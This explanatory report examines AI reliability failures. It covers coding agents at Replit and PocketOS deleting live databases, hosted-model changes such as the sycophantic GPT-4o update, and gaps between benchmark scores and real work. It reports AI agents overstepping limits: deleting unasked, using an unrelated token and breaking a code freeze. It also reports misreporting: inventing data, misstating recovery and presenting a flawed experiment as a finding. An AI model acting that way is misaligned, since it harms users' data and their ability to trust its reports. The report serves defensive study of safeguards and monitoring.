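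Reporters can make such errors harder to trace. SaaStr's account describes eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze. In The Register's report, the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, and Lemkin seems to be saying that he told it eleven times not to invent data.

A timestamped log of the commands would be much better evidence of what the agent did than the agent's own account. Finding out why would take an experiment. Replit could restore a copy of the project to the moment before the deletion and run the agent 100 times, half with the empty query result and half with a normal one. If the agent deleted data mostly after the empty result, that result was probably a cause. The agent's account would still be useful as a suggestion of what to test.

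### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The PocketOS case is better documented because the hosting company, Railway, published its own account. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened on April 24, 2026. An agent in Cursor, a coding tool, was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, or virtual disk. The volume held PocketOS's live database.

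To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a kind of password that lets software send commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. He says that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway's process for issuing tokens made it easy to pick the broadest kind.

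Both may be partly right. Railway's narrower tokens limit access to one workspace, project or environment, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe one that permits only changes to domains. A token limited to PocketOS's live environment might therefore still have let the agent delete the volume.

Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. A volume deleted through its dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, but a deletion command sent directly by software took effect at once. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

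The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the latest copy Crane could find was three months old. He restored that copy and spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while customers were arriving to collect cars.

Railway had other backups, which it keeps off-site in case of disasters such as a data center fire. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, spoke to Crane on Sunday. Global Community Weekly's *AI Agent Deletes Startup's Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says* reports Cooper's explanation for the delay, which was that a support engineer thought a colleague was already dealing with the problem, so nobody worked on the request for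 more than 24 hours. Most of the outage was therefore due to poor communication within Railway, not to technical difficulty in recovering the data.

Some engineers think the agent played only a minor part in the incident. The technology publisher O'Reilly ran an article arguing that AI amplifies existing problems rather than causing them. An earlier incident supports this view. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), posted on April 13, a Railway customer reported that they had used the same command and deleted the wrong one of two volumes, apparently without an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. Railway therefore had a warning about the missing delay eleven days before the PocketOS incident. Railway later recovered PocketOS's data, so that employee may not have known about the disaster backups.

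But the agent was still seriously at fault. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, whereas the other customer meant to delete a volume and picked the wrong one. The agent also used a token meant for another purpose. A human contractor who did this would probably lose the job, even if the hosting company should have made the deletion reversible. Railway's weak safeguards made the damage from the agent's error much worse, and fixing either the safeguards or the agent's behavior would have prevented most of the harm.

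### Instructions and permissions

Both agents had instructions that should have discouraged what they did. An instruction in a prompt is text that the model processes with the rest of the conversation, so it makes some actions less likely but doesn't remove the agent's ability to take them. The surrounding software runs the commands the model produces, and the database checks only whether the account has permission to carry them out. In the Replit incident, the account had that permission, and the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Two days later, Lemkin tried to impose another freeze, which he said the agent broke within seconds.

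A permission works differently from an instruction in the prompt because separate software checks every request against a list of allowed actions. If the agent's account can only read a database, the database rejects a command to delete it, regardless of what is in the prompt or why the model issued the command.

The difference grows with use. Suppose an agent has a reason to break an instruction on 1,000 occasions and has a 99.9% chance of following it each time. If the occasions are independent, the chance that it breaks the instruction at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

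Instructions can also have gaps. Crane's agent cited a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a program that tracks changes to code, so the rule, read literally, doesn't cover a request to a hosting company. The agent mentioned the wider principle only after the deletion, when Crane asked for an explanation.

Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's duties as carefully as those of a junior employee, but limiting its access as if it were untrusted software. The agent should not be able to waive these limits. Software checks can fail too. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict the agent. But engineers can fix such a bug and test the fix, whereas they can't tell from reading an instruction when a model will ignore it.

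### Ordinary safeguards

Engineers have long protected live systems from human mistakes, and the same methods work for agents. Each would have helped at a different point in the two incidents:

| Safeguard | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live systems | The agent would have deleted only test data | Already in place, but the token reached the live system |
| Narrow access rights | The database would have rejected the deletion | A token for domains only would have failed |
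| Reversible actions | The rollback did undo the deletion | A 48-hour delay would have let Crane cancel it |
| Human approval | Lemkin could have refused the command | Crane could have refused the command |
| Tested backups | Lemkin would have known that the agent was wrong about recovery | Crane would have known that he needed a copy elsewhere |

The PocketOS case shows that a test system isn't enough if the agent can find a key to the live one. Companies therefore need to limit the agent's account and keep such keys out of any files the agent can read. But an agent that can't touch the live system can't repair it either. SaaStr suggests granting temporary access with explicit authorization and recording what the agent does, which seems a reasonable compromise for occasional repairs.

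Requiring human approval may not prevent a mistaken deletion. If the PocketOS agent had asked for permission to delete a volume identified by a long string of letters and numbers, Crane might have agreed, since the task concerned the test system. For the approval to be informed, the request would have to state that the volume held live customer data. People also stop reading requests if they get too many, so it makes sense to reserve approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

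Requiring approval seems to have worked in a later case at Railway. In May 2026, danniel-porto (2026) reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that the company's own agent had erased a live database. According to Railway's automated reply, the deletion was only a proposed change, which was later discarded without taking effect.

Undo features work even when the agent, the user and the hosting company all misjudge an action. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to commands sent by software, and Replit keeps a removed live database for seven days. These periods are long enough for somebody to notice that an entire database is missing, but they may be too short to catch a subtler error, such as an agent changing a few hundred prices. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a false tip that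 a Claude model sent to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026, which Anthropic took about two months to detect and report.

Backups are the last defense, and they help only if the agent can't delete them too. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes another such case. Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online community for data specialists, was using Claude Code to move a website between servers when the agent deleted both the live system and its backups. A company can reduce this risk by keeping a copy with a different provider, under a password the agent can't access, and by regularly practicing a full restore to check that the backup is complete and learn how long recovery takes.

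### Why one deletion can outweigh hundreds of small errors

The expected loss from a type of error is the expected number of times it happens multiplied by its cost. In an invented example, a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a year. The agent makes a small mistake in 2% of them, and each mistake costs $50 to correct. In one task out of 20,000, it permanently deletes live data, which costs the company $400,000.

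The company can expect 200 small mistakes a year, costing $10,000 in total. It can also expect one deletion every two years on average, costing $400,000 each time, or $200,000 a year. Deletions make up about 0.25% of the errors but about 95% of the expected loss.

The company could buy a model that makes half as many errors of both kinds. Or it could keep the current model and make deletions reversible, so that each deletion costs $2,000 in lost time.

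| | Small mistakes | Deletions | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current arrangement | $10,000 | $200,000 | $210,000 |
| Model with half the errors | $5,000 | $100,000 | $105,000 |
| Current model, reversible deletions | $10,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

Making deletions reversible saves far more, even though the agent's success rate stays at 98%. A success rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk of using an agent, and for the same reason Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score.

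The company may not discover the problem from experience. It has a 61% chance of getting through the year without a deletion, in which case the agent's mistakes seem to cost only $10,000. A test with 1,000 tasks would have a 95% chance of missing the problem. The company therefore has to consider what the agent can delete, as well as what it has deleted so far.

Expected loss may also understate the danger for a small business. A large company can absorb a $400,000 loss every other year, but one loss of that size could bankrupt a company like PocketOS.

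### How often this happens

Nobody knows how often coding agents delete live data, because public incident databases don't record how much the agents are used overall. Lemkin and Crane both had reasons to write publicly about their incidents, and Crane's post received more than 6.8 million views. Companies that restore a backup are less likely to report the deletion. But some public reports are mistaken, as danniel-porto's seems to have been.

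*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 140 respondents by the technology publication VentureBeat. Among those whose organizations use autonomous agents, 32% said they already allowed certain changes to live systems based on automated tests, without human review, and another 24% were working toward this within a year. Together these groups made up 56%, down from 75% in July, while the share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

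The question was about what organizations permit or plan, although the headline describes the result as a fall in trust. A company can trust its agents more than before and still keep human review because a regulator or an important customer requires it. The permission also covers only certain changes, often low-risk ones, so the 32% are not necessarily letting agents delete a database.

The size of the drop is uncertain too. About 118 of the August respondents worked at organizations that use autonomous agents, so even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The sample wasn't random, because respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and different people answered in July and August. More of the August respondents had the final say over buying AI (53%, compared with 44%). Plumb points out that the figure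 also fell within this group, from 88% to 61%, so their larger share in August can't explain the whole drop. But the July and August respondents could differ in other ways, such as the size of their companies. Company policy usually changes slowly, so some of the 19-point drop in a month probably reflects who answered.

In the same survey, 61% of respondents whose organizations test agents and other language-model features before release said that at least one had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers in the previous year. The question covered failures of any severity, including those caused by faulty code, and the survey did not count deletions separately. It also counted organizations rather than tasks, so a company with one failure in a million tasks would give the same answer as a company with one in a hundred.

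## A hosted model that changed without its users knowing

Most companies that build on a foundation model send each request to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the model on its own servers and can change it at any time. If a change makes the model worse, these companies may not notice, because its answers still arrive on time and look normal.

An ordinary outage is much easier to spot. OpenAI (2026) describes one in June 2026 that lasted about two hours, during which customers got error messages, slow responses and failed logins. Monitoring software detects these signs automatically, but it doesn't detect when a model's reasoning becomes less careful.

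Providers can also change a model's behavior without retraining it. They may edit the system prompt (standing instructions added to every conversation), store the model's numbers less precisely to save money, or move the model to different chips. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on X, ran with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

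### Three faults at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining about worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Models affected | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to mid-September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
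| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | Not published |
| Wrong choice of next word | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | Late August to September 12 | Not published |

The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs. The answers from those servers were worse, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the fault much more common. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

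Some users had a much worse experience than others because the routing was "sticky", so a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Suppose 1,000 users send 50 messages each and 0.8% of the messages, or 400, go to the wrong server. If the errors are independent, about 330 users are affected, most of them only once. If the routing is completely sticky, eight users get 50 bad answers each and the other 992 notice nothing. The eight would be right that the model had become much worse but would have trouble convincing anyone else.

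The corrupted output came from a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible token. The error occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

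The fault in choosing the next token began with an attempt to fix an earlier fault. Anthropic's software normally discards the least likely tokens and picks at random among the rest, according to their probabilities. In December 2024, engineers noticed that it sometimes dropped the most probable token too, and added a workaround. They later found that some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens as the most probable.

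In August 2025 Anthropic corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). Even turning on debugging tools could make the fault appear or disappear. Anthropic has since replaced the shortcut with an exact but slightly less efficient method.

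### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic runs benchmarks before a release, has engineers try the model, and first deploys changes to a small "canary" group. None of these checks revealed the problem. Anthropic says its benchmarks were too noisy, and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token may not change the final score.

The routing fault was also hard to measure when it affected few requests. If the wrong server cut the success rate on a task from 80% to 40%, sending it 0.8% of requests would lower the overall rate only to 79.7%. A test with 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so it couldn't detect that drop. Sending the wrong server 16% of requests would lower the rate to 73.6%, which the test would probably detect if its questions took the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic did not run its quality tests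 continuously on the live system, but it has promised to do so.

User complaints were the best evidence, but they were confusing because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's routing change. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's public status page, announced on September 12 that the company had found the causes. The routing fault had begun more than five weeks earlier.

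### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Anthropic's faults were accidents in running the models, but OpenAI introduced one through a deliberate update. In April 2025, it released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a flaw that its tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model was too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

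OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning. A model writes responses to a prompt, the training software scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. Other changes concerned the model's memory of users and newer training data.

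Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can write a candid reply or a flattering one:

| | Main signal | User ratings | Score if ratings count for 20% | Score if ratings count for 50% |
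|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Both signals score each reply as before, but the heavier weight on ratings now gives flattery the higher combined score. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which covered subjects such as math, coding and personality. A small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real traffic, also seemed to like it. However, some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, although some of its researchers were already studying related problems. The company decided to rely on the offline and A/B test results and release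 the update.

The A/B test was weak evidence because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which show whether people liked the answers but are a poor measure of whether the answers were good for them. The training had just rewarded the model for earning good ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter would also do well in the test.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong and edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first public explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

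The company then added flattery tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems with hallucination, deception or personality, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, because it had not actively announced this one and its release notes had included too little detail about the changes.

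### Changes to the software around the model

A product can also get worse when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 that led to a new wave of complaints:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits could make the program seem frozen. It restored the old default on April 7.
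- On March 26, it introduced a feature meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the agent gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction to keep final responses under 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

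A message in the program explained the first change, but most users kept the new default. The second change contained a bug that human and automated code review missed. Anthropic's staff often used a different build of the program from customers, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions.

At least one customer had noticed a problem in her own data. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD analyzed thousands of sessions and concluded that the model had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year. Anthropic's changes can explain only part of this, because the first was made in March. Either something else changed in January or February, or her measure reflected a difference in the work or in how the program displayed its reasoning.

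The complaints continued to hurt Anthropic after it fixed the faults. Fortune (2026) reports that several heavy users said they had canceled their subscriptions, and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses.

Complaints don't always lead to one clear cause, though. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated reports that its coding agent, Codex, had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. In a growing share of sessions, the software also replaced a long conversation with a summary to make room for more, and tests confirmed that Codex did worse the more often this happened within a session. Users could experience that as a worse model even if the model had not changed.

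### Why the same input can give different outputs

A customer who gets two different answers to the same question can't conclude that the provider changed anything. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In practice, answers vary even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. Horace He explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025.

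Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

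A common explanation is that a chip does many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. He argues that this isn't the main cause, because the calculations that language models use to produce text rarely work this way. When he repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were identical.

The variation comes mainly from other people's requests. A server processes several requests together, and the software divides up the additions differently depending on the number of requests. The order of the additions for the same question can therefore differ between busy and quiet times. This changes each probability only slightly, but the change matters when two tokens are almost equally likely. Once the model has picked a different token, everything it writes afterwards can differ.

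He asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so the variation was harmless at that point. It could matter more if the model were nearly tied between approving and refusing a refund, and it adds to the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured in customer-service agents.

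The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a version with an average slowdown of 34% and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducing results. Few providers are likely to accept such a slowdown for all their traffic. Even with the remedy, answers may change when the provider updates its chips or software.

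### What changed in ChatGPT in 2023

A model's answers can vary even when the model hasn't changed, so detecting a change requires comparing many answers. In the best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On a set of opinion questions, GPT-3.5's June answers differed from its March answers 27% of the time. When they ran the same version twice, the answers differed only 2.8% of the time for March and 7.0% for June, so randomness can't explain most of the change.

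The results that attracted the most attention were GPT-4's apparent declines in math and coding, but they were weaker evidence of lost ability than they seemed. The share of GPT-4's coding answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When the researchers removed the extra text, the share of correct programs rose from 52% for the earlier version to 70% for the June version. The model had become better at programming, but an application that ran its output directly would have stopped working.

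The math test asked whether a number was prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that the first version of the study used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would get a perfect score. Its own test with composite (non-prime) numbers suggested that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. The two findings are compatible because the critics had excluded numbers with a factor below 30. Most composite numbers in the range tested are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so the March version could identify many of them with a simple check. The June version usually skipped the step-by-step working that the prompt asked for, and the March version had scored only 60% without it. Users with that prompt did get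 less accurate answers, but mostly because the model's response to instructions had changed. Zou told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it is very difficult to say whether such a model is getting better or worse in general.

### What a customer can do

A customer has three main defenses. It can request a fixed version of the model, repeat its own tests regularly, and use canary traffic, which means trying a change on a small share of real requests first. They would have worked differently against the changes described above:

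| Change | Fixed version | Repeated tests | Canary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's routing fault | No help | Unlikely to detect it at 0.8%, more likely at 16% | Could help if some requests went through another platform |
| Anthropic's corrupted output | No help | Could detect stray characters or broken code | Could help if some requests went through another platform |
| Anthropic's fault in choosing words | No help | Might detect it with many repetitions | Could help if some requests went through another platform |
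| GPT-4o's flattery | Would avoid it, but ChatGPT users had no such choice | Would detect it if the tests included bad plans and false beliefs | Would detect it only with a better measure than users' approval |
| Claude Code's changes in 2026 | A fixed model would not help | Could detect some of them, with long sessions | Could help with updates the customer controls |

Many providers offer a general model name, which they can point at a newer version, and a dated name for one particular version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT-5 under a general name in which the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed within two months. A dated name protects users from deliberate updates, but only until the provider retires that version. In 2023, OpenAI kept old versions for just a few months.

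A fixed model name also doesn't guarantee identical service. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) at ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the average rate for all providers, OpenAI would have had about six, so some providers seem more stable than others. The researchers couldn't confirm the changes, because two of the providers they contacted didn't reply and two declined to give details.

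This kind of monitoring costs only about $0.14 a year per endpoint, but fewer than a quarter of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, return the probabilities it requires. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the text of the replies and costs a thirtieth as much as alternatives. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied, so that even a small change in the model alters the answers.

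Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe another approach that works from the text alone. Their system sends 800 short requests every few hours and measures how much the new answers differ from the earlier ones. To allow for randomness, it mixes the old and new answers, repeatedly splits them at random, and checks how often a random split produces a difference as large as the real one. If this almost never happens, the model has probably changed.

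In trials, the system detected a new model, new serving software and reduced numerical precision at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a small change in sampling temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about a model hosted by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

Such an alarm shows that the answers have changed, but not whether they are better or worse. To find that out, a company needs regression tests, which repeat tasks that used to work and check that they still do. The tests should run the answers through the company's own software, a step that would have revealed the formatting marks in GPT-4's code immediately. They should also compare individual answers. On medical exam questions, GPT-4's score fell by about 4 percentage points between March and June 2023, but 12% of its answers changed,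 because the new version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

The test conditions matter too. Short tests in new sessions would have missed Claude Code's memory bug, because it appeared only after a user had been away for an hour. A company that set the amount of reasoning itself would have avoided the lower default in March. Checking live answers for corrupted output is simpler than running a benchmark. A program can count Thai characters in English replies or test whether code compiles. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters.

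Canary traffic is most useful when the customer chooses to upgrade. The customer can send 5% of requests to the new version and compare the results before moving the rest. If the provider changes the model for everyone at once, both groups of requests get worse together, so comparing them doesn't reveal the problem. A company can partly avoid this by sending some requests through another platform. Anthropic's models also run on Amazon's and Google's clouds, where the corrupted output and the fault in choosing words never occurred. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A large customer comparing Google's platform with Anthropic's own on August 31 might have noticed a difference and moved its traffic until Anthropic fixed the fault.

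## Professional work that benchmark scores did not predict

Benchmark scores can be a poor guide to how well a model will do a company's own work. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, compared models' benchmark scores with their performance on tasks from its own work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, but Astra scored 17 percentage points lower than Fable on Epoch's tasks. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

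### Doing Epoch's job

Epoch had published a first round of this test in October, with slightly older models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the setup in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models received 11 tasks from five kinds of work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt per task and no human help.

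People then graded the work by hand against a rubric listing what Epoch would expect from an employee's work. The score is the share of rubric items a model meets, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could leave the task to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

The November results come from Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The index scores for the first three models come from Epoch's newsletters, including *The Epoch Brief* by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026).

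| | Benchmark index | Epoch's own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | about the same as Fable 5.2 | 65% |

OpenAI's new model did better than its predecessor on the index but no better on Epoch's work. The tasks or the graders' habits may have changed between rounds, so comparisons within one round are safer. The index may still help predict larger differences. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, generally trail on benchmarks, and in October they struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding.

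The models came closest to human work in data center research. Epoch uses satellite images and public sources to track the construction of very large AI data centers (Epoch AI, 2025). Two Claude models analyzed a data center about as well as a contractor would. That is a lower standard than the one for employees, presumably because an employee checks a contractor's work before Epoch publishes it.

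In the research tasks, Hong repeatedly found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that reviews its own drafts for a company may therefore approve work that a manager would send back.

### An experiment with a faulty setup

In one task in the October round, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other language models. This included setting a token budget, which limits how much text a model can write, including its reasoning. Astra set the budget too low, and 22% of the runs were cut off before giving an answer. Hong and colleagues report that Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

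In an invented example, two models each give the right answer in 80% of the runs they finish. The first reasons briefly and always finishes, while the second reasons at length and hits the length limit in 22% of runs. If the researcher counts a missing answer as wrong, the first model scores 80% and the second scores 0.78 × 0.80, or about 62%. The researcher would conclude that the first model is much more capable, when the experiment mainly measured how long each model's answers were.

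An experienced researcher would probably open a few of the failed runs, see that they stopped in the middle of the reasoning, and repeat them with a larger budget. This requires doubting the experiment before believing a surprising result, but it takes no special knowledge.

The example also shows why a score of 65% doesn't mean 65% of the work is done. Suppose the rubric for such a task has 20 items, and the model meets 13 by choosing a good question, writing working code and producing clear charts. If one of the seven it misses requires the conclusions to follow from the data, somebody has to repeat the experiment. Hong and colleagues point out that models may also earn most of their points on the easier items. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

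A model can have a high average score and still finish very few tasks. If a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each of 20 items, it would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be higher, but another benchmark shows a similar pattern. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, which gives models projects built from thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, yet it met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks. The stronger models' mistakes were also harder to notice, because these models met the obvious requirements but missed details scattered across several files.

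### Code that passes the tests

Software is easier to check than research reports because an automated test can show whether it works. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, gives an agent a bug report from an open-source project and a copy of the code. The agent writes a patch (a set of code changes), and the benchmark runs the project's tests on the patched code.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge a patch into a project's code.) They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. A benchmark score of 60% would therefore correspond to about 30% of bugs fixed to the maintainers' satisfaction.

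Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict when they know they are in a study, so METR needed a baseline. According to LeadDev, the researchers mixed in human-written patches without telling the reviewers which were which. In an invented example, if maintainers accepted 70% of patches that the projects had already merged and 35% of AI patches that passed the tests, the adjusted acceptance rate would be 35/70, or 50%. METR's own estimate of one half includes an adjustment of this kind. The share of AI patches rejected varied by model, from about half to two-thirds.

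The Decoder reports that many of the patches the maintainers rejected had failed to fix the underlying problem, so their objections went beyond style. For example, suppose a calendar program crashes on February 29, and the project's test checks that date only in 2024. A patch that adds a special case for 2024 would pass the test, but the program would crash again in 2028.

METR does not present the result as a basic limit on what agents can do. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they had no chance to revise their patches after a review, as a human developer normally would. An agent given the comment "this only works for 2024" might well have fixed the problem. The study is therefore most relevant to a company that merges any code that passes its tests.

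Benchmark designers have begun to include maintainers' judgments in the score. For FrontierCode, which the AI company Cognition published in June, more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours writing tasks and grading rules for their own projects (AI Beat, 2026). The rules cover, among other things, whether the patch works and whether it breaks other features. This should make the scores more meaningful, but it took at least 800 hours of experts' time, which helps explain why most benchmarks rely on automatic tests.

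### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete. Human evaluators compare each AI agent's work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

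The first results came out in October 2025. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 0.8%. These rates correspond to six and two of the 240 projects.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest results, from mid-2026. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% (about 38 projects), Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% (about 20) and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3% (about 15). The best rate had risen sixfold in about eight months, and has probably risen further since, because these results predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

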